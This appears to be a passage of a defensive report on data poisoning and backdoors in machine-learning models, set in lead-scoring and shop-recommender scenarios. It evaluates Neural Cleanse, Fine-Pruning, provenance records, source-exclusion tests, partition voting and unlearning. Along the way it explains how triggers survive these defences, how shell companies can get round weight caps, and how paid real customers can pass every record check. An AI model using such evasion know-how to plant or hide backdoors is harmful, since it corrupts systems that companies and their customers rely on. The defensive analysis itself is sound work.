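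### Reconstructing a trigger

A client who buys a finished model may never see its training records. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this situation. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) classifies it as a model inspection method that does not assume access to poisoned data.

If a model contains a backdoor, a small change should be enough to push any input to the attacker's label. Neural Cleanse looks for such a shortcut to every label in turn. For label $y$, it solves

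$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(y,\; f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ selects which parts of the input to replace, $\Delta$ holds the replacement values, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term falls as the altered inputs move towards label $y$, and the second penalises large masks. After repeating the search for every label, the method compares mask sizes. A mask much smaller than the rest suggests a backdoor.

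Each mask's score is the distance of its size from the median size, divided by the median of those distances and then by 1.4826 to express the result in approximate standard deviations. A score above 2 counts as suspicious. Tajalli and colleagues trained three neural networks on each of five data sets, and every score for the poisoned models was below 2.

Twelve of these fifteen tests could not have succeeded, because four of the five data sets have only two labels. With two labels, the median mask size is halfway between the two masks, so both are equally far from it. The score divides each mask's distance from the median by the median distance, which is the same number, and then by 1.4826. The result is always 0.6745, however small one mask is. Eleven of the twelve reported scores are between 0.66 and 0.68. The test would have the same problem with a lead-scoring model that predicts "converted"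 or "not converted".

The forest-cover data has seven labels and provides a real test. The three backdoored networks scored 0.003, 1.52 and 0.005, while the clean ones scored 0.009, 0.67 and 1.91. A clean network had the highest score, so the method missed CatBack there, but this is three tests on one data set.

Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between a network's internal numbers, has the same flaw and also missed CatBack every time. On the two-label data, eleven of its twelve scores are almost exactly −0.394, the natural logarithm of 0.6745.

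### Disabling a backdoor

A company can also try to remove a backdoor without locating the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the observation that some backdoors depend on neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary inputs. Their method has two stages:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activity. Remove the least active neurons one at a time until accuracy falls below a set limit.
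2. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little further on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone often leaves the backdoor in place. Clean inputs do not activate its neurons, so training on clean data tends to leave those neurons unchanged. The table shows the attack success rates for three image and speech tasks.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
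| Recognising faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

The traffic-sign attack is harder to eliminate because any wrong answer counts as a success. Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests, and fine-tuning took minutes. Liu and colleagues caution that they tested only one family of networks and cannot guarantee that the method works against every backdoor.

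Tajalli and colleagues repeated the test on CatBack with two transformers, removing up to 90% of the neurons in certain layers before fine-tuning. The attack's success rate was between 93% and 100% before this treatment. The second column below gives the share of rows that already have the attacker's label, which is roughly the success rate of a trigger that has no effect.

| Data | Rows with the attacker's label | FT-Transformer after fine-pruning | SAINT after fine-pruning |
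|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 24% | 25% | 84% |
| Bank Marketing | 47% | 23% | 99.96% |
| Forest cover | 49% | 99% | 66% |
| Credit-card fraud | 0.2% | 0.15% | 91% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 53% | 64% | 78% |

Tajalli and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning failed in more than 75% of cases. The census and credit-card figures for FT-Transformer are close to the shares in the second column, which suggests that the success rates include rows that already had the attacker's label, although the bank figure is well below its share. If the rates do include those rows, fine-pruning did better than Tajalli and colleagues conclude, removing the backdoor from FT-Transformer on the census, bank and credit-card data and most of it on HIGGS. On the bank data, however, FT-Transformer's ordinary accuracy fell from 86% to 81%, and SAINT's backdoor was untouched. A company could not have predicted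 one model's result from the other's.

Fine-pruning requires records known to be clean. If a shop draws them from the same log as the poisoned records, fine-tuning may teach the model the trigger again.

### Options for boosted trees

Tajalli and colleagues do not report results for the neural-network defences on XGBoost. One possible workaround is to train a small neural network on the same leads, remove the rows that Spectral Signatures flags as suspicious, and train the trees on the rest. This depends on the network also learning the trigger, which it may not do as well as the trees. On the bank data, for example, the simple BadNets trigger worked much better on XGBoost than on TabNet.

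A company could also search for triggers by testing combinations of form values, since a lead form has far fewer possible values than a picture. Eight menus with ten options each allow 56,000 combinations of three values. Testing each combination on 100 ordinary leads takes 5.6 million predictions, which is manageable for boosted trees. Any combination that sends almost every lead to the top of the list deserves investigation. The search would also find combinations that really do indicate good leads, and it would miss a trigger such as "1,437 employees" in a field where people can type any number. None of the experiments described here tested either approach.

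### Retraining

If a company knows which records are bad, it can delete them and train a new model. Removing the influence of the trigger rows undid the backdoor in the boosted-tree experiment described earlier.

Routine retraining is different because the bad records may still be in the table. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that scheduled retraining could remove triggers over time, based on their test with shifted data. In that test, CatBack largely failed against TabNet after retraining but still worked against SAINT. TabNet's 19% on the census data is below the 24% of rows that already have the attacker's label, so the trigger had probably stopped working there.

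The paper does not state whether the poisoned rows stayed in the training data. If they did, retraining alone is unlikely to explain TabNet's result, since the original attack also worked by training a model on poisoned rows. The shift in a quarter of the columns is a more likely cause, perhaps because it altered the trigger. A company whose data stays stable might see no such benefit.

Shifted data did not always weaken the trigger. In another test, Tajalli and colleagues left the models unchanged and replaced a random quarter of the values in each test row. Ordinary accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%, but the attack still succeeded on 91% to 99% of rows.

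The parameters from which retraining starts also matter. Tran and colleagues train the new network from scratch after removing suspicious records, whereas Zhang's carmaker starts each monthly update from the previous month's parameters, which could preserve a backdoor. Liu and colleagues found that the traffic-sign backdoor still worked 92% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data.

A model trained from scratch still learns from the real clicks and sales calls that the poisoned model influenced. If a company suspects one supplier but cannot identify the bad records, it can train one model with that supplier's data and one without, then compare the two models' scores. To do this, it must have recorded where each lead came from.

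## Provenance checks on records, labels and models

Staff can rarely work out afterwards where a lead came from, especially if the CRM stores resold leads under the reseller's name. A company therefore needs to save a provenance record when each click or lead arrives. The table lists what the record should hold, with invented examples.

| What to record | A click in the camping shop | A lead from a supplier |
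|---|---|---|
| Source | The recommendation list on the tent's page | Supplier 17, which bought the lead from affiliate 204 |
| Account | The customer's account and device | The supplier's login, and the person's email address and phone number |
| Time | The server's clock at the moment of the click | When the person sent the form, and when the supplier uploaded it |
| Collection method | Website, app or partner site | Web form, phone call, trade fair or bulk upload |
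| Consent | The customer's privacy settings at the time | The exact wording the person agreed to |
| Later changes | The customer returned the item on 4 May | A data vendor changed the company size from 40 to 400 |
| Who set the label | The customer, by clicking | The salesperson who accepted the lead, or the finance system that logged a payment |
| Model in use | The version that recommended the item | The version whose score prompted the call |

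The label needs its own provenance entry because it usually comes from someone other than the lead's supplier. Old values also need to be kept. If a vendor's update changes the company size on 300 leads, a team can reverse the update only if it still has the earlier figures.

Some of these entries are easier to fake than others. Anyone can edit the campaign name in a tracking link, but a supplier can't easily hide which login uploaded a file or which bank account received the fee. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, give a similar example from banking. Someone who misreports card transactions can alter many details, but not the account the bank posts them to.

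In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI joined agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing guidance on protecting training data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, lists the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. For a sales team, these could mean leads from an unreliable supplier, outcomes that someone has altered in the CRM, and customers whose behaviour has changed since training. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most shops and sales teams are outside this main audience but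 face the same risks.

### Checks before training

A website usually learns about a click from a message sent by the visitor's browser, and a script can send the same message without opening the page. Signed events make this harder:

1. When the server shows Ana a list that includes the water filter, it creates a token with her account, the item, the time and a random number.
2. It combines the token with a secret key to calculate a signature, which nobody can produce without the key.
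3. If Ana clicks, her browser sends back the token and the signature.
4. The server recalculates the signature. It rejects the click if the two signatures differ, if the token has expired, or if it has already received that random number.

Signed tokens block scripts that invent clicks on pages nobody opened or resend one real click repeatedly. A program that loads pages as a normal browser does will receive valid tokens, so signing would probably not have stopped Yang and Gong's fake visits.

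The next check covers outcomes that partners report, such as bookings or sales. The company gives every click an identifier and looks up that identifier in its own log when a partner reports an outcome. The click should exist, come from that partner, precede the outcome by a plausible interval, and have no other outcome attached. Suppose a partner reports 500 bookings, of which 430 match, 40 reuse a click from another booking, and 30 have no click at all. The company can leave those 70 out of training while it investigates. It shouldn't label them as failures, because real customers who block tracking or switch from a phone to a laptop can also produce unmatched bookings.

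For leads, the company can also confirm the contact details by sending a code that the person has to enter on the website. A confirmation link is weaker evidence because email security software that opens links could confirm the address by itself. In the net neutrality case, a message to the people named might have exposed the fraud. However, a fraudster who enters their own phone number will pass the code check. To find out whether the person works at the hospital named on the form, someone has to call the hospital's main number.

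The company should check sales outcomes against its accounts. Each lead labeled "won" should match an invoice and a received payment, and the company should repeat the check after the refund period. In the earlier example, the supplier with 40 fakes had 60 accepted leads, of which only 20 had paid. If the company stores acceptance and payment in separate columns, it can see that gap and train on payments. The check also catches employees who mark leads as won without a sale.

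These outcomes take time to become reliable. Suppose 10% of leads eventually buy, but only half of the buyers do so within 30 days. A company that labels leads after 30 days records a 5% rate, and may teach the model that slow buyers such as hospitals never buy. Holding back recent leads until most sales have closed fixes this and gives staff time to find fake ones before the model trains on them. However, the model then learns about new products and customers later.

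A company can save a fixed copy of each training set and calculate its hash, a short string that changes completely if even one lead's outcome is changed. The company stores the hash where people who can edit the CRM can't reach it, then calculates it again just before training to check that the data hasn't changed. Hashing each day's records separately also shows which day's data changed. Legitimate changes, such as deleting a customer's data at their request, need a new hash and a note of who made them.

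If a table already contains fake leads when it is hashed, the hash protects them along with the real ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) therefore suggests provenance and integrity protection for datasets that have already been cleaned.

### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo and colleagues use provenance to find the bad records in the first place. They assume that an attacker controls some sources but not all, so poisoned records will cluster by source. Their method needs a set of trusted records, which the company has verified itself or collected under tight control:

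1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as a device, an account or a supplier.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another with one group left out.
3. Test both models on the trusted records.
4. If the model without the group does better, drop the group permanently.
5. Repeat with the next group.

An older method, RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), does the same for individual records. One bad record rarely changes a model much, so testing a whole group makes the harm easier to see. It also requires fewer tests. A company with 10,000 leads from 20 suppliers would need to test 20 groups instead of 10,000 records.

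Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of data-collecting devices, some of which sent only poisoned records. The model was a support vector machine, a standard classifier. There were two possible labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows part of their results.

| Records per device | Devices under attack | All poison removed | No defence | RONI | Grouping by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
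| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 88.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 50 | 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| 70 | 30% | 93.0% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% |

When the attacker controlled 30% of the devices, grouping recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy and RONI recovered almost none. At 10%, grouping clearly helped only with the smallest groups. With 50 records per device, grouping did worse than no defence, probably because it threw out honest devices. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly dropping a group can do a lot of damage. Chance may explain some of the differences, because with 50 records per device, accuracy after filtering was higher when the attacker controlled half of the devices (83%) than when the attacker controlled 40% (74%).

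The method also needs a fair amount of trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, grouping needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to perfect detection. In another test, on pictures of handwritten digits, accuracy levelled off near its best at 150 trusted pictures. The training set had only 120 pictures, so the defender might have done just as well by training on the trusted pictures alone, but Baracaldo and colleagues did not make that comparison.

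They also describe a version for companies with no trusted data. It puts half of each source's records in a training set and half in an evaluation set. To test a source, it removes that source's records from both halves, because a dishonest supplier's records would otherwise be used to judge that supplier. In a small simulation, removing the bad source from the training half alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the source would have been kept. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. One line of the printed algorithm keeps only the rejected source's evaluation records instead of deleting them, so the written description is the safer guide for implementing this version.

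### Five suppliers as an example

Suppose a company buys leads from five suppliers. Its staff have checked 1,000 past leads against payments and found that half had bought. The table follows the version of the method that uses trusted data.

| Supplier tested | Accuracy with the supplier | Accuracy without | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 82.1% | Keep |
| B | 84.0% | 83.6% | Keep |
| C | 84.0% | 87.2% | Drop |
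| D | 87.2% | 87.4% | Drop |
| E | 87.4% | 86.0% | Keep |

If the models trained with and without C's data disagree on 60 of the trusted leads, and the one without it is right on 46 of these and the other on 14, the evidence against C is strong. The gap is 32 leads. If C's data made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the gap would typically be about √60, or 8 leads.

The evidence against D is too weak to justify dropping it. If those two models disagree on 30 leads, one is right on 16 and the other on 14. That is a gap of 2, and chance alone typically produces a gap of 5 or 6. The method as written still drops D, so a company should require a minimum improvement.

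D might also be the only supplier of hospital leads. If the trusted set contains no hospitals, the test can't detect what the company would lose. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a related conflict, in which training methods that protect small groups have trouble telling legitimate records from poisoned ones.

Rare sales also make accuracy a poor check. At the order rate of Zhang's carmaker, 1,000 randomly chosen trusted leads would contain only 15 orders, so accuracy would hardly change whatever the model learned. The company could deliberately include more buyers, as in this example, or count the orders near the top of the ranking.

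### Why a backdoor can pass this test

Supplier B may have sent 2,000 good leads and 50 forged ones that carry a trigger. If none of the 1,000 trusted leads has the trigger, the backdoor has no direct effect on the measured accuracy. Removing B would lose the 2,000 good leads and lower accuracy from 84.0% to 83.6%, so the method keeps all of B's leads, including the forged ones that create the backdoor.

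The forged rows might also reduce ordinary accuracy a little, but a half-point loss, as in CatBack's 1% test, would mean only five more errors among the 1,000 trusted leads. Baracaldo and colleagues considered only attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in standard performance measures because they cause a large drop.

The company could also give both models in each pair thousands of invented leads with different combinations of form values and look for the largest differences in score. If the model learned the trigger only from B's rows, a lead with the trigger might score 90% on the model trained with those rows and 10% on the one trained without them. B's genuine specialities would also cause differences, so staff would have to check whether the real leads behind each difference had paid.

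This fails if B and E each send 50 rows with the trigger, because removing either supplier leaves enough rows for the model to learn the trigger. Baracaldo and colleagues leave cooperation between sources to future work. They suggest, but don't test, starting with a model trained only on trusted records and adding one source at a time. That would suit this case better, because B's rows and E's rows would be tested separately.

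### Limiting what one source can do

A company can also restrict every source in advance, without deciding which ones are honest. One way is a weight cap. If source $s$ sent $n_s$ records and the cap is $M$, each of its records counts as

$$w_s = \min\left(1, \frac{M}{n_s}\right)$$

With a cap of 500, each of 2,000 leads from one supplier counts as a quarter of a lead. This stops a large supplier from dominating what the model learns about everyone else's leads. It doesn't correct the supplier's own acceptance rate, because 60 acceptances out of 440 leads is still 13.6% when both numbers are divided by four.

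A cap also doesn't reliably stop a trigger. In the earlier XGBoost example, the first tree raised the score of 50 trigger rows from 10% to 56%. At a quarter of the weight, it would still raise the score to about 35%, and later trees would raise it further. An attacker can also avoid the cap by dividing the leads among four shell companies, so the cap should apply to whoever receives the money. The water-filter maker's twenty accounts bought each item only once, so a cap per account would not affect them, but a cap on accounts that share a payment card might.

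Partition voting sets a stricter limit. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training records into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every new case. Suppose 51 models vote 40 to 11 that a lead will buy. Corrupting one part can at most move one vote from the winning side to the losing side, which narrows the gap by two. After 14 such changes the vote is 26 to 25, and the result stands. The fifteenth could reverse it. In general, the number of corrupted parts that can't change the result is

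$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, including a backdoor, as long as the new lead itself would not fool a clean model.

The number of parts that a supplier's fakes can reach depends on how the company divides the records. Levine and Feizi assign each record by a hash of its contents, so a supplier's 40 fakes would land in about 28 of the 51 parts, twice as many as the vote can tolerate. If the company instead assigns records by supplier, all 40 land in one part. The proof still holds, because it applies to any fixed rule that depends only on the record. However, the supplier field must be reliable, and a company with 20 suppliers could fill at most 20 parts.

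Lead scores are percentages instead of votes, but taking the median score works in a similar way. If an attacker controls 14 of 51 models, the median will stay between the 12th and 40th lowest scores that the 51 models would have given if they were all clean.

### The cost in accuracy

With more parts, each model gets fewer records. The table shows results for two sets of pictures. The last column shows how many training pictures can be added or deleted while the method still guarantees the right answer on half of the test pictures.

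| Data | Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy to recognise, so 50 examples per model are enough. CIFAR-10 is harder, and with 250 parts the individual models are right only 35% of the time. Their votes are then so divided that even the guarantee weakens.

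Splitting the training data among many models loses almost no accuracy when only the labels are in doubt. Each model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi kept 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts this way, and could tolerate 392 false labels. A company would be in a similar position if it had confirmed that its leads are real people but did not trust their recorded outcomes. The gain may not carry over to lead scoring, because it depends on a network learning useful features from unlabelled pictures, and a table of leads may offer less to learn.

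Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested voting among models on a dataset of 1.28 million pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 18.3% with 16. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a black square. With 32 poisoned pictures, voting among 16 models cut the attack success rate from 70% to 23%, but with 384 the two rates were nearly the same, at 98% and 97%.

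Lead scoring is an easier task because it has only two labels, but sales can be scarce. If 1.5% of 10,000 leads order and the leads are divided among 51 models, each model learns from about 196 leads, of which about three ordered. All 51 models might then predict "no order" for everyone, which would make them extremely hard to poison but useless. Wang and Feizi suggest first training one model on a small fraction of the data, which takes little compute, and checking whether its accuracy is acceptable before dividing the rest.

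Better designs may reduce this drawback somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting to obtain stronger guarantees. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

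### Voting by user and by month

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains recommenders on separate random samples of users and recommends the items they suggest most often. On MovieLens-1M, each sample contains 500 of the 6,040 users by default. If an attacker adds ten fake users, about 42% of the samples contain none of them. Without an attack, the share of the top ten recommendations that users had rated fell only from 27.0% to 26.3% with an item-based method, and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with BPR.

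The default is 100,000 recommenders. Each recommender can serve only the users in its own sample, so each user gets votes from about 8% of the recommenders. On a larger data set, Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 because training took more computation.

Their guarantee also has a gap that matters to sellers, because it ensures only that a certain number of the recommended items will stay the same, whatever a limited number of fake users do. If the number is eight out of ten, an attacker could still put a target item in one of the other two places, and promotion requires only one. Jia and colleagues present the method as a defence against attacks that degrade recommendations in general.

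A company can also divide its training data by date. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, observe that an attacker may be able to add any number of records but usually can't backdate them to before the attack began. Suppose a company trains a new model on each month's leads and has the latest twelve models vote on each new lead. An attacker who started three months ago controls at most three votes, even with a million fake leads. If the nine older models vote seven to two, the worst possible result is seven to five. The protection ends if the attack lasts long enough to affect most of the models, and older models may be wrong about recent customers.

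### Records for the model itself

Even if the training data is sound, someone could replace or edit the finished model. The team that trains it should record the hash of the training snapshot, the code version, the settings, and any earlier model that training started from, then sign the finished file with a private key. The server that runs the model checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses any file that fails. This keeps the server from running a file that was changed after signing, but whoever holds the key can still sign a backdoored model.

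A second team can check that person's work by repeating the training. The same data, code and settings should produce a file with the same hash. Levine and Feizi needed this repeatability for their proof, and achieved it by sorting the training records and fixing the random seeds. Different chips or software versions can still cause small rounding differences that change the hash. The teams could then compare the models' predictions instead, but two models that agree on ordinary leads may still differ on a trigger. Repeating the training also can't reveal poisoned records, because both runs would produce the same poisoned model.

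This check is most valuable when an outside trainer would otherwise deliver only a finished model. The client can ask for the code, the settings and the complete training set, and run the training on its own computers. In the single-node attack on LightGCN, the attacker added extra terms to the training loss, so retraining with the ordinary loss would give a different model. If a trainer had added invented users to the data, as in BadRec, the client would find users in the training set who do not appear in its own logs.

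A client whose recommender is built on an open LLM can repeat the final training on its own product data but not the LLM's original training, so it has to trust the publisher for that part. Boosted trees take much less computing to retrain. At Zhang's carmaker, each month's model starts from the previous one, so the records would have to go back to the first model.

### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

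When a company identifies bad records, the snapshots show which models were trained on them. Identifying the records can be difficult if staff know only that the model gave worthless leads high scores. *UTrace* (2024) belongs to a field called poisoning traceback, in which researchers try to trace a model's error to the records or participant that caused it.

The fastest repair is to roll back to the last model trained before the attack, if the company has kept the signed file. The restored model will lack everything learned since then. The company also needs to know when the attack began. If it finds fake records from March and restores the February model, but the supplier began sending fakes in January, the restored model will also have been trained on them.

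Retraining takes longer but keeps the good data from after that date. The company removes the bad records from the snapshot and trains from scratch. The attack can also affect real outcomes, because inflated scores prompt calls. If each record includes the name of the model that prompted the call, the company can leave out outcomes from the attack period or give them less weight. It should also correct any false outcomes it sent to advertising platforms.

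Unlearning, which undid the backdoor in the boosted-tree experiment, changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records. Partition voting makes exact unlearning simple, because the company only has to retrain the models whose parts of the data contained bad records. To remove the 40 fakes, it would have to retrain one of the 51 models if it had divided the data by supplier, or about 28 if it had divided the records by hash.

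After any repair, the company should test known triggers on the new model and compare the results with those from a model trained without the bad records. Alston & Bird advise companies to update their incident response plans and audit existing AI projects. An audit would show in advance whether the old models and snapshots are available.

### Paying real customers to click

A purchase can pass all of these record checks and still mislead the model. Suppose the water-filter maker pays real campers to buy its filter along with a tent. The accounts are genuine, the server signs the clicks, and the payments clear. The checks show where the records came from, but not why the campers bought the filter.

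This objection is correct for individual records, but the checks still affect what an attack costs. In the camping shop, fourteen joint purchases were enough to put the filter ahead of the lantern. If a tent costs $200 and the shop accepts returns, the maker could buy fourteen tents through its own accounts, return them and get the $2,800 back. If the shop counts purchases only after the return period ends and leaves out returned items, the maker has to keep the tents for the purchases to count.

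It would be cheaper to find fourteen people who want a tent anyway and give each of them a free $20 filter, for a total of $280. But a free filter with every tent is also an ordinary sales promotion, and it leaves the same pattern in the data. If the offer goes through the shop, the provenance record can include the discount, and the shop can give those purchases less weight. If the maker pays the campers privately, the shop probably won't find out unless a camper reports it. The shop could then look for other buyers who came through the same link in the same week.

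Lead suppliers can do the same. A supplier that earns $50 per accepted lead could pay someone $10 to fill in a form and answer a salesperson's call, and keep $40. Confirming the contact details would not help, because the person is real. The scheme loses money if the supplier earns its fee only after the lead pays a $500 invoice.

Weight caps and partition voting work regardless of motive, so they also limit the influence of paid customers, as long as other sources have good data on the same kind of lead. They help little if one supplier sends all the hospital leads. A cap would then reduce the influence of all the hospital data, and in a vote by supplier only one model would have been trained on it. The company would have to check those leads itself by calling a sample of the hospitals and waiting to see which ones pay.
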